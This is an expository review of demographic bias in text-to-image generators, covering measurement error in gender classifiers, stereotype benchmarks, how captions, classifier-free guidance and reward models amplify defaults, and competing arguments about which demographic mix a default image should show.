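All these studies count labels, and a classifier can get labels wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose that a share q of the people in a set of pictures look like women, and that the classifier labels a fraction $e_w$ of the women as men and a fraction $e_m$ of the men as women. The measured share of women is then

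$$\hat{q} = q(1 - e_w) + (1 - q)\,e_m$$

If q is 0.9, $e_w$ is 0.2 and $e_m$ is 0.02, the measured share is only 0.72. Generating more pictures doesn't reduce this error.

Something like this may have affected Gupta and Brown's results. They used DeepFace, a program trained mainly on real photographs, and found that men made up 45% of the social workers drawn by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 71% to 80% of those drawn by the three older versions. They also found that most hair stylists were men. By contrast, Girrbach and colleagues, whose five models included Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, found women in about 90% of pictures of social-work jobs. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), which covers 12 occupations, reports that hairdressers were mostly women.

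One of Gupta and Brown's two researchers checked 50 of DeepFace's labels and agreed with 48. With a sample that small, the true accuracy could still be only about 87%, and we can't tell whether most of the errors are women labeled as men. The studies also used different prompts and mostly different models, so the classifier is only one possible explanation for their differing results.

Girrbach and colleagues' classifier did better, with 228 of 229 labels correct, though this test also used photographs of real people. Generated people may be easier to classify, since Vandewiele and colleagues saw no androgynous figures in their 15,000 pictures. When Girrbach and colleagues added "nonbinary" to the possible labels, the classifier assigned it to 332 of about 5.7 million cut-outs. This count doesn't measure how often the models depict non-binary people, because non-binary people have no standard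 appearance.

Race and skin colour are even harder to measure. Balestrio cites experiments in which lighting and background changed a person's apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale, a set of ten reference shades. To reduce this problem, Balestrio corrected the colour balance of each picture and measured only facial skin, but make-up and redness can still affect the result.

Researchers can make images easier to label by asking for a clear view of the face. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), an audit of 27 systems, used prompts that specify a whole face looking at the camera. But a nurse posing for the camera is a different picture from a nurse at work, and a small change of wording can affect who appears.

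### One scene, three prompts

Teotia and colleagues compared default pictures of everyday objects with pictures made on request. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for scenes that evoke stereotypes about people. Each scene has three prompts. For one scene, the neutral prompt is "A person sprinting on a track field", the stereotype prompt asks for a Black person, and the anti-stereotype prompt asks for a White person. The rest of the prompt stays the same.

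The stereotypes come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of sentence pairs that researchers use to test language models for bias. A language model turned the pairs into 4,705 candidate scenes, and Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, drew each prompt three times. Two vision-language models acted as judges and scored every picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype. If N is the neutral picture's score, S the score of the picture that asked for the stereotype and A the score of the one that asked for its opposite, the scene's lean is

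$$L = |N - A| - |N - S|$$

A positive value means the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype than to its opposite. They kept the 1,831 scenes for which at least one judge's average was positive.

For these scenes, Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of the neutral pictures and the opposite in 5%. The 52% is not a rate for prompts in general, because Dai and colleagues chose the 1,831 scenes for leaning towards the stereotype. This selection also included some scenes that leaned that way by chance. The researchers made new pictures for 300 of the chosen scenes and 300 of the rejected ones. In the new pictures, 61% of the chosen scenes leaned towards the stereotype, down from 87% in the original pictures, and 9% of the rejected scenes did. These figures imply that about 29% of all 4,705 scenes lean towards the stereotype. That is not a general rate either, because every scene was based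 on a recorded stereotype.

Prompts meant to be neutral also sometimes hint at one side. A language model checked 300 of the candidate scenes and classified only 37% of the neutral prompts as free of such hints. In the other scenes, the prompt's wording may account for some of the lean.

Dai and colleagues also gave the neutral prompts to three other models, including two recent commercial ones, and had one of the judges score the pictures.

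| Model | Average stereotype score (0–5) | Pictures that matched the prompt | Requests that returned a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 3.49 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 3.39 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 3.22 | 77.9% | 100% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.16 | 98.2% | 78.8% |

Nano Banana 2's lower score is hard to compare with the others because the model returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, including 44% of those about race. The scores also depend on the judge. On a smaller set of scenes, a third judge gave scores about half as high but still ranked GPT Image 2 first and Qwen-Image second.

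### When the prompt contradicts the default

The study's most informative results come from prompts that named an attribute. Dai and colleagues grouped the scenes by how many of Qwen-Image's three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, then checked whether the model had followed these requests.

| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Scenes | Requests for the stereotype that succeeded | Requests for the opposite that succeeded | Requests for the opposite that produced the stereotype |
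|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 38% | 39% | 3% |
| One or two | 398 | 81% | 53% | 12% |
| All three | 765 | 97% | 54% | 31% |

Where the default was strongest, requests for the stereotype succeeded in 97% of cases and requests for the opposite in 54%. The 97% is partly a result of the default itself, because a model that always draws a man for some job will also draw one when the prompt asks for a man, even if it ignores that word.

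The last two columns are better evidence of what a default does. Requests for the opposite succeeded no less often when the default was strong, but they failed differently. When there was no default, most failures showed neither attribute, whereas with a strong default, nearly a third of all the pictures showed the stereotype that the prompt had contradicted. The effect was larger in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In the scenes where its own default was strongest, 38% of requests for the opposite succeeded and 48% produced the stereotype.

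A second judge, GPT-5.4, put Qwen-Image's default rate at 37% instead of 52%, mainly because it more often labeled pictures as showing neither attribute. The two judges chose opposite attributes for fewer than 1% of pictures. GPT-5.4 also found a large gap between the two kinds of request where the default was strongest, 97% against 59%. The direction of the results is therefore more certain than the exact rates.

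Some attributes don't show in a picture, such as whether a man painting at an easel is gay. For sexual orientation, disability, nationality and socioeconomic status, the two explicit requests both succeeded in at most 12% of cases, and the judges answered "neither" for more than 70% of the neutral pictures. A low default rate for these attributes therefore doesn't mean that a model is free of the stereotype. Judges can also mistake props for people's attributes. Two of them scored a picture of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies at 4 out of 5 for a stereotype about men, while human raters gave it an average of 0.42.

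### A correlate that acts like part of the role

Qwen-Image draws a man for the prompt "a mover helping with relocation". When Dai and colleagues asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it still drew a man in every picture they sampled. Those pictures are wrong regardless of how many movers are women, because the prompt specified a woman.

Given a prompt for a woman moving furniture, Qwen-Image still depicts a man. In cases like this, the model treats a demographic trait that correlates with a role as if it were part of the role. Nothing about moving furniture depends on the mover's sex, so a person could replace the man with a woman and leave the boxes and the van unchanged. Ignoring the stated sex would make more sense with a prompt for a male nun, because nuns are women by definition.

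The evidence supports this conclusion for some requests, but not for the models' concepts of roles in general. Even where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, more than half of the requests for the opposite attribute succeeded, so the link between role and attribute is often strong but not fixed. Many of the benchmark's contrasts also aren't demographic. One triplet asks for a smart chess player and a dumb one, and a model may fail to draw the dumb one because it is unclear what a dumb chess player looks like. The overall success rates combine such cases with requests for women and men.

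A model with a strong default may still follow explicit requests that go against it. In Vandewiele and colleagues' study, six models drew 3,000 female nurses when the prompt left sex open, but the researchers never asked for a male nurse. GPT Image 2 had the highest stereotype score of the four models in IMPLICIT-Bench and also matched its neutral prompts most often. It might well draw a woman mover whenever a user asks for one, but Dai and colleagues tested explicit requests only in Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

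## How training and tuning strengthen the most common depiction

A model that draws only men as movers may have learned this from training pictures that show only men, or its training and settings may have exaggerated a milder imbalance. Comparing its pictures with the workforce can't show which happened. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about an early audit of Stable Diffusion, which found that the model's pictures were more stereotyped than real-world statistics. The training data might have been too. To find out where an imbalance grows, researchers have to compare each stage's output with its input.

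### Captions that mention only the unusual

Many image models learn from captioned pictures collected from the web. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the people in one such collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. Of nearly 200 million cut-outs of people, about 42% showed men and 35% women, and the rest were mixed or unclear. About 28% showed people who looked White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, although the software couldn't assign a race to more than half of the cut-outs.

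Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether Stable Diffusion makes the imbalance in its training data worse. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. They then generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". If T is the percentage of women in the training pictures and G the percentage in the generated ones, the amplification is

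$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones. Those shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so the amplification, A, is 15 points. The average across all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points. This seems paradoxical because training is supposed to make a model match its data.

The way people write captions explains much of this effect. Among the training pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated the person's gender, compared with 30% of those for men. Suppose 20 of 100 mechanics in the data are women. At those rates, about 6 women and 56 men would have captions that don't mention gender, so women would make up about 10% of the pictures with such captions. Test prompts don't mention gender either, so the share of women in the model's output should be closer to 10% than to 20%.

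Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts.

| Training pictures used for the comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions closest to the prompt in wording | 6.76 points |
| Closest captions, without gender words | 4.35 points |

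Using captions worded more like the prompt also helps when a job title is ambiguous. Some captions with "president" refer to the presidents of companies and sports teams, whereas the prompt mostly produced images of heads of state.

Finally, the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, and the amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates the amplification a little, because some captions, such as "young female mechanic", specify the gender. For captions without gender words, the amplification was 2.05 points.

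Most of the apparent amplification came from comparing two different kinds of text. Identifying this cause doesn't make the pictures more balanced. Someone who types "an engineer" still gets a woman in one picture out of ten, because people tend to write the plain word when the engineer is a man. Some amplification remained unexplained even in the closest comparison, ranging from 1.11 points for the "face" prompt to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of…".

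That study used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are now old. Girrbach and colleagues later tested the link between data and output on a much larger scale. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated the share of women in the pictures whose captions contained each word. They also generated 100 pictures of each kind of person with each of two early versions of Stable Diffusion. The share of women in the data accounted for 63% to 64% of the variation between words in the share of women in the generated pictures.

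The paper describes this as predicting 60–70% of the models' gender bias. This is strong evidence that the models inherit associations from captioned pictures, but little evidence about whether they amplify them. Suppose women make up 40%, 50% and 60% of the training pictures for three words, and 20%, 50% and 80% of the generated ones. The training data would predict the output perfectly, even though the model had tripled every departure from an even split. For race, the results were inconclusive because too few captions went with pictures of people who weren't White.

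### A push towards the prompt

Learning from the data is only part of how a diffusion model arrives at a picture. At each denoising step, many programs run the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and then exaggerate the difference:

$$\text{prediction} = \text{unconditional} + s \times (\text{conditional} - \text{unconditional})$$

This technique is *classifier-free guidance*, and s is the guidance scale. Suppose the network's estimate for one number in the array is 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.3 with "a nurse". If s is 1, the program uses 0.3, as it would without guidance. If s is 3, it uses 0.5, which is further toward "nurse" than the network's own estimate. Higher scales make pictures match the prompt better but reduce their variety.

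Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give an idealised account of the effect. The guided model favours pictures in proportion to

$$p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^s$$

where p(x) is the probability of picture x with an empty prompt and p(c | x) is the probability of the prompt c given the picture. For "a nurse", p(c | x) is a kind of cue validity: it measures how strongly the things in the picture point to a nurse.

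A simplified version for groups follows if every picture of a woman fits the prompt equally well, and likewise every picture of a man. Let q(a) be the share of group a without guidance and u(a) its share with an empty prompt. Then

$$q_s(a) \propto q(a) \left(\frac{q(a)}{u(a)}\right)^{s-1}$$

If the empty prompt produces equal numbers of men and women, this amounts to raising each share to the power s and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. For a 70/30 split and a scale of 3,

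$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} = \frac{0.343}{0.370} \approx 0.93$$

The split becomes about 93/7, although the network has learned nothing new about the role.

The guidance formula has the same form as Bordalo and colleagues' model of stereotypes, with s − 1 in place of θ and pictures in general as the comparison group. Guidance involves no memory or belief, so the two are alike only mathematically, but their shared form explains why both turn a moderate difference into an extreme one.

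At 7.5, the usual scale for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the formula would turn a 70/30 split into 99.8/0.2. Real models don't follow the formula exactly, because pictures within a group don't all fit the prompt equally well and denoising only approximates the idealised distribution. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### When guidance favours the majority

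Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, isolated the effect of guidance in a toy experiment. They trained a small model on coloured digits, where the digits represented occupations and red and green represented two genders. The share of red in the training data ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. With guidance off, the generated shares were about 2 percentage points from the training shares. The gap widened as the guidance scale rose, and about two thirds of the change came between the two lowest settings.

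They also tried an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier steers the model. When they trained the classifier on data with the colours reversed, the same diffusion model amplified in the opposite direction. Since only the classifier had changed, guidance must have determined the direction of amplification.

Kim and colleagues compared pictures that real text-to-image models made at low and high guidance scales, using 25 occupations and four ways of wording the prompt. Guidance had a more consistent effect on mostly male occupations than on mostly female ones, especially in FLUX.2, a recent open model.

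| Effect of raising the guidance scale | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male jobs: cases in which men's share rose | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Average rise in those cases | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Mostly female jobs: cases in which women's share rose | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average rise in those cases | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

This may be because, under the group formula, guidance raises a group's share if the group is more common with the prompt than with an empty prompt, whether or not it is in the majority. The next table applies the formula to two baselines at a guidance scale of 3.

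| Women's share without guidance | With guidance, if the empty prompt gives 50% women | With guidance, if the empty prompt gives 60% women |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 3% |
| 55% | 65% | 45% |
| 65% | 86% | 74% |
| 70% | 93% | 85% |

With the 60% baseline, a job that is 70% male becomes 97% male, but one that is 70% female becomes only 85% female. A job that is 55% female becomes majority male. Seshadri and colleagues left reversals like this out of their averages.

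Kim and colleagues found signs of such a baseline. In Stable Diffusion 3, guidance had no net effect on jobs for which about 61% of the pictures made at a low guidance scale showed women. In FLUX.2, this balance point was 63%. When they changed the empty prompt's vectors to make them more "male", the balance points moved to 52% and 50%. This is good evidence that the baseline matters, because they left the network and the job prompts unchanged. It also helps explain why earlier audits found amplification more often in mostly male occupations. A model that leans towards women when the prompt is empty can, for that reason, lean further towards men when the prompt names a job.

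The source of the lean towards women is less clear. Web pictures contain more men than women, and the makers of these two models haven't published their training data. Kim and colleagues suggest that someone may have rebalanced the data or the training objective. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the balance point was on the male side.

The baseline can also magnify small differences in wording. In the table, two wordings that give 55% and 65% women end up 29 points apart. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real models, where switching from one neutral prompt to another could move an occupation from the female side of the balance point to the male side.

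Guidance also changed the mix of the four racial groups tested in Stable Diffusion 3, but not in a consistent direction. The largest group's share rose in images of authors and fell in images of singers and scientists. For gender, the evidence shows that guidance amplifies imbalances between men and women in several open models, often though not always in favour of the majority.

### Why raters' preferences can narrow the output

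After the main training, developers often tune an image generator on human preferences. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score any output, and developers then adjust the generator to produce outputs that score well.

In a 2025 paper on "Verbalized Sampling", Zhang and colleagues found that annotators tend to favour answers to which an untuned model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct (as summarised in Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*). Zhang and colleagues call this preference for familiar text *typicality bias*.

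A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Let π₀(y) be the probability of output y before tuning and π(y) its probability afterwards. A common method maximises the average reward r(y) minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \right]$$

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form:

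$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If we define π* by this formula and substitute it into the objective, the objective equals a constant minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π*. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Now suppose the reward contains a multiple of the original log-probability, so that r(y) = t(y) + α log π₀(y), where t(y) is the true quality and α the strength of the typicality bias. Since e raised to the power (α/β) log π₀(y) is π₀(y) raised to the power α/β, the solution becomes

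$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{t(y)/\beta}$$

Among outputs of equal quality, tuning raises every probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the power is 3, and two equally good outputs with probabilities of 70% and 30% end up at about 93% and 7%. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) sharpens the distribution more. More preference data doesn't help if the new raters have the same bias, because the calculation already assumes that the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly.

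But the formula applies to single outputs, and a model can draw a vast number of different pictures of a nurse. If a model could draw only 100 pictures of nurses, each equally likely, and 70 showed women, raising all the probabilities to the third power would leave them equal, so women would still appear in 70% of its pictures. A preference for likely pictures narrows the mix of people only if individual pictures of women are more likely than individual pictures of men, or if raters and reward models respond directly to the person's sex. The derivation therefore shows how tuning could strengthen a demographic default, but whether it does depends on which pictures image reward models score highly.

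Tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's output. Skobelev and colleagues trained four language models on ordinary examples of people's survey answers, without a preference score. Three of the four initially gave answers that were much too uniform, but with enough examples all four came close to the variety of the human answers. This training rewards a model for matching a distribution, whereas a reward model scores each output separately and doesn't measure variety across outputs.

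### Reward models that respond to race and sex

The best evidence on pictures comes from *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested scoring models that developers use to filter training pictures, tune generators and choose the best of several results. The models included PickScore, ImageReward and HPS, which were trained on human preferences, and CLIP and VQAScore, which measure how well a picture matches a text.

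One group of tests used sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's apparent race or sex. Scores differed between men and women, though they should have been about the same within each set if they measured only quality and fit to the prompt. On average, 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest differences for each scoring model named occupations. The scores generally favoured the sex that held most of the jobs in an occupation, and the size of the difference correlated with women's share of the American workforce in each occupation. The only exceptions were a substantial number of mostly female occupations in which pictures of men still scored higher.

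For race, HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". This looks more like a general bias toward pictures of White people than an association between race and particular jobs.

These results show a demographic bias in the scores, but they don't show that raters caused it. PickScore and HPS are adjusted versions of CLIP, which didn't learn from raters' choices. Girrbach and colleagues found that the gender associations of CLIP models closely follow the captions in LAION-400M. The same web captions could therefore influence a default both through the pictures a generator learns from and through the model that scores its results. Typicality bias among people who rate pictures is still plausible but unconfirmed.

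In another test, Abdel Magid and colleagues left three fast image models unchanged and adjusted only the starting noise, step by step, to raise the image's score. Each prompt named one of 15 jobs and a setting but no race or sex. For each job, the researchers first searched for starting noise that produced a person of a particular race and sex, such as a Black woman for the doctor prompt.

| Score the program tried to raise | Pictures of non-White people that became pictures of White people |
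|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Pictures of White people almost always continued to show White people. More than 39% of the pictures of women also changed to show men with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP.

The size of these changes calls for some caution because the researchers had to search for noise that gave unusual results. Such results may be fragile, so almost any adjustment might have returned the picture to the model's usual default. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the effect differed greatly between scores, and more of the non-White people kept their apparent race when the program was set to lower the score instead. The direction of the effect is well supported, but the percentages don't show how much a normal batch of pictures would change.

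The experiment also didn't involve tuning any model's weights. It shows that searching for high scores can change who appears in the images. The same effect is therefore likely when developers use these scores to tune a model, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate it.

Choosing among finished pictures can have a similar effect without any tuning. Suppose a model draws men in 70% of its pictures of some job, and a program generates four pictures and returns the one with the highest score. If pictures of men always score higher, the user sees a woman only when all four pictures show women, which happens about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). A weaker tendency for men to score higher would have a smaller effect in the same direction.

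### Typical scrubs and typical sex

Neither guidance nor an overall score distinguishes the features a role depends on from those that merely accompany it. The next table illustrates this for nurses, using the invented town of 10,000 workers. The town's workers represent the pictures that an empty prompt would produce, and the group formula applies to each feature separately.

| Feature | Nurses with it, without guidance | At a scale of 2 | At a scale of 3 |
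|---|---|---|---|
| Wears scrubs | 90% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| Is a woman | 87.5% | 98.2% | 99.8% |

Guidance makes the nurse's uniform appear more reliably, which is what users want. But the same calculation reduces the share of nurses who are men from one in eight to about one in 400. Someone who checked only whether the pictures looked like nurses would count the overall change as an improvement.

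Images can become more uniform without scoring noticeably better on quality. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of denoising steps. With more steps, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%. A standard quality score also rose at first, but it soon levelled off while the share of men kept growing. The score was a version of HPS, so it isn't a neutral measure of quality.

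A high score doesn't guarantee a clearer picture of a role. When Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised pictures of people for PickScore, the share that a classifier labelled as sexual or otherwise unsuitable rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. If a nurse's uniform disappears, the picture loses a useful cue to the role, even if its score rises.

In their matched pictures, scores differed more between men and women in a set of plain faces than in a set that showed people at work, with uniforms and suitable backgrounds. The person's sex may substitute for other clues when a picture contains little else to connect it with a job.

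Preference data make it hard for a reward model to distinguish the features raters value from those that often appear alongside them. Suppose a rater comparing pictures of nurses chooses a sharp picture of a woman in scrubs beside a patient over a blurred picture of a man in a plain shirt. The rater may have cared only about the focus and the patient, but the data record only the choice. If most good pictures of nurses also show women, a reward model can predict many such choices equally well by rewarding the scrubs, the bedside setting or the woman's sex. Pairs that show a man and a woman doing the same work, in the same clothes and with equal clarity, would separate the effect of sex from the others.

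## Which mix of people a default should show

A nurse's work doesn't depend on the nurse's sex, but we can't infer from this how often a generator should draw a nurse as a woman. Men can do the job whether they appear in 13%, 50% or 80% of the pictures. Anyone who prefers one of these figures has to defend a *target distribution*, the mix of people that a default should match.

The table gives six candidates and the share of women that each implies in the United States. The figures for chief executives come from Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*

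| Target | Chief executives | Registered nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Current job-holders | 33.0% | 87.3% |
| Residents of the country | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Equal shares for each category | 50% | 50% |
| A corrective mix | Depends on the correction | Depends on the correction |
| The user's stated choice | Whatever the user asks for | Whatever the user asks for |
| No target | None | None |

For sex, the resident share and the equal share are almost the same, so the main choice is between matching the workforce and showing about half women and half men. For race or religion, the workforce, resident and equal shares can all be far apart. If nobody sets a target, the training captions, the guidance scale and the reward models determine the mix without anyone having to justify it.

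### Chief executives in text

Zheng and colleagues studied language models, so their results concern written characters, not pictures. They asked six models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Zheng and colleagues say the outputs alone can't show whether this is a success or a failure, because that requires a standard to compare them with. They call this the "missing-target problem".

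The problem is real, but this example is easier to judge than it sounds, because 77% women is well above all three numerical targets. If a model showed women half the time, the chance of at least 23 women in a batch of 30 would be about 0.3%. Only a corrective mix that strongly favoured women, or a decision to have no target, could justify these results. A model that showed women 40% of the time would be harder to judge, because 40% is above women's share of the workforce but below their share of the country's population.

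We also can't infer from the results what image models do. Five of the six image models that Vandewiele and colleagues tested drew mostly male hospital directors. The texts could also leave race out, and a typical batch of 30 never mentioned it when the prompts didn't ask for it.

### The argument for the resident share

Zheng and colleagues defend the resident share for ordinary prompts that name a job and a place. In outline, their argument is:

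1. An invented character has no true sex or race, so no single output is a mistake.
2. Repeated generation distributes something that matters, the possibility of appearing in the role.
3. When a prompt names a place, the people whose representation matters are the residents of that place.
4. Each resident counts equally.
5. So each group's share of the characters should match its share of the residents.

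They don't claim that this is the only defensible target. Someone who rejects a premise can defend a different target, and the numbered steps make it easier to see where people disagree.

The claim that invented characters have no true identity is right for "a nurse", though not for prompts about real people or events. But it applies only to single outputs, and a batch can misrepresent a group even if every output in it is plausible. Suppose a hospital group invents 1,000 American nurses to simulate how many will take maternity leave. If half of them are men, the simulation will give a bad answer. Similarly, a lesson that uses 30 pictures to teach pupils who runs large companies today will mislead them if the mix is wrong. Zheng and colleagues accept that matching the real workforce can be a legitimate aim in workforce simulation and historical reconstruction, but they argue that accurate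 statistics don't establish that aim by themselves.

The idea that repeated generation distributes a possibility comes partly from research on the media, where the sociologist Gaye Tuchman wrote in 1978 of the "symbolic annihilation" of women. A group's absence from many programmes or pictures can matter even when each one is unobjectionable. But generating a picture doesn't by itself make anyone visible. A thousand pictures that stay on one person's computer do less for a group's visibility than one on a billboard, yet they count a thousand times as much in the distribution. Matching shares is also only one possible standard. A designer could instead require that each sex appear in at least 10% of the pictures, and both a default of 87% women and an even split would meet that requirement.

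Most readers will disagree with the choice of residents over job-holders. Zheng and colleagues argue that the place in a prompt such as "a nurse in Nigeria" identifies the society the character represents, while the job describes only what the character does. Leaving a group that lives in that society out of the role therefore requires a reason. The makeup of the current workforce isn't such a reason, because it results from schooling, barriers to entry, hiring practices and discrimination as well as people's own preferences, and a table of job-holders doesn't separate the fair causes from the unfair ones.

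Zheng and colleagues take this view of the place as a premise, and they acknowledge that other groups could have a claim, such as a country's citizens, the intended audience, speakers of the language and the people who will use the system. Borders and migration shape who lives in a country, so the resident population isn't a neutral fact either. Many prompts, including "a nurse", name no place, and for these the argument leaves open whose residents to count.

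Residents include children, so applying the same reasoning to age would make some surgeons eight years old. The obvious reply is that surgery requires years of training, so the reasoning works only for attributes that aren't central to the role. But if training can exclude children, someone may ask why we shouldn't also count only trained people when we choose the share of women, since most trained nurses are women. The best answer is that a child can't yet have the training, whereas a man could have it but usually doesn't, for reasons that are part of the dispute. That answer seems right to me for a picture meant to show who can be a nurse, but it has much less force for one meant to show who nurses are.

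Equal weight then turns a group of people into a percentage. Let N be the number of residents, n_a the number in group a, and w the weight of each person. The group's share is

$$P^*(a) = \frac{w\,n_a}{w\,N} = \frac{n_a}{N}$$

The formula doesn't include the job, so the target is the same for nurses, chief executives and cleaners. In the United States, about half the nurses shown would be men, roughly four times their share of the profession. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reconsider basing the target on residents, since the arithmetic is correct.

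### Equal shares and corrections

Equal shares give every category the same weight, however many people it contains. With two sexes this makes almost no difference, but with race the target depends on how a statistics office draws its categories. Canada's official classification, as Zheng and colleagues use it, has 13 categories. Seven are Asian groups, such as Chinese, Filipino and Korean, which together make up about 17% of residents. Equal shares would give these groups seven thirteenths of the characters, or 54%. If the statistics office merged them into one category, their share would fall to one seventh, or 14%, even though the population was the same. The resident target would give them about 17% in both cases.

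A corrective mix deliberately shows some groups more often than their numbers would suggest, for example to make up for past exclusion. One simple version multiplies each group's resident share P(a) by a weight ω_a and rescales the results:

$$P_{\text{corr}}(a) = \frac{\omega_a P(a)}{\sum_b \omega_b P(b)}$$

Raising a group from 10% to 30% while leaving everyone else's weight at 1 requires giving it a weight of about 3.9. Nothing in the formula justifies choosing 3.9 over 2 or 10. Zheng and colleagues therefore regard correction as a set of possible targets. Anyone who defends a correction must say which groups to raise, by how much and why, and which groups will appear less often as a result.

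A group's small size isn't enough to justify giving it more weight in the default, because size doesn't determine how much disadvantage a group faces. Men are a minority of nurses, but a case for showing more of them would need another reason, such as encouraging boys to consider nursing. A high share also doesn't show that a correction is working as intended. If a model depicts 90% of chief executives as women, its makers might have intended that result, or they might have pushed all roles towards women without noticing the effect on this one.

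### How much the choice changes the verdict

Zheng and colleagues built a test called AP-Bench to measure how far models are from the resident target. It contains 51,840 English texts about six jobs in 12 places. Half the prompts left the demographic details open, and the other half required the model to state the character's gender, race, religion and sexual orientation without specifying them.

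The main scores use the prompts that asked for these details, and they cover race, religion and sexual orientation but not gender. Each score is a Jensen–Shannon divergence from the resident shares, on a scale from 0 to 1. The six models scored between 0.508 and 0.606. A model that matched the resident shares exactly would score no more than about 0.033 by chance, so small samples can't explain scores this high.

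Sexual orientation contributed the most, with scores from 0.78 to 0.93. At those scores, few of the characters were straight, compared with at least 94% of the people in the reference surveys. A prompt that requires a stated orientation may itself encourage an unusual one, so these figures don't describe ordinary stories. They are even less informative about pictures, which seldom show a person's religion or sexual orientation.

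More generally, the scores depend heavily on the target. When Zheng and colleagues changed the target from resident shares to equal shares and kept the texts the same, the scores for individual combinations of place, job and attribute changed by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model.

For gender, the important choice is whether a default should match the mix among residents or among job-holders. The next table applies the same measure to an imaginary model that depicts every American nurse and chief executive as a woman.

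| Role | Distance from the resident target | Distance from the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurse | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Chief executive | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The model does equally badly on both roles when judged against residents. Against the workforce, it does quite well on nurses and worse on chief executives. An average over many jobs can hide this difference. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison of six American jobs, switching from residents to the workforce changed the models' average gender scores by only 0.03 to 0.06, because improvements for some jobs cancelled out losses for others. The score for a single job typically changed by about 0.14 to 0.17.

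### A target that the user declares

A designer could let each user choose the target. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) presents a system for image generators that does this. The user can ask for equal shares, for statistics from a particular country or the whole world, or for a mix of their own. If the user asks for statistics, a language model looks for them and returns percentages, its sources and a confidence score. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures among the prompts. In the paper's example for "doctor", the percentages are 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, so a set of 100 pictures would use 55, 20, 6 and 19 prompts.

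Nizam and Davis ask whether a system can meet a target that someone has declared, but leave open which target is right. Zheng and colleagues ask what could justify declaring a target. These aims are compatible, but they lead to different uses of job statistics. Nizam and Davis's system will use the statistics whenever a user requests them. On Zheng and colleagues' account, the statistics are the right standard only if the user wants pictures that reflect the workforce.

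The system made pictures much more varied in tests on 30 occupations and six other prompts. With one version of Stable Diffusion, 69% of the people in high-status jobs originally had the second-lightest of six skin types, and fewer than 2% had either of the two darkest. When Nizam and Davis asked for equal shares of the racial groups, these figures became 27% and 30%. They measured the remaining error as

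$$\text{error} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

where p_i is the observed share of skin-tone group i and q_i is the target share. With light, medium and dark groups, and a target of one third for each, the average error over all the occupations fell from 0.129 to 0.030.

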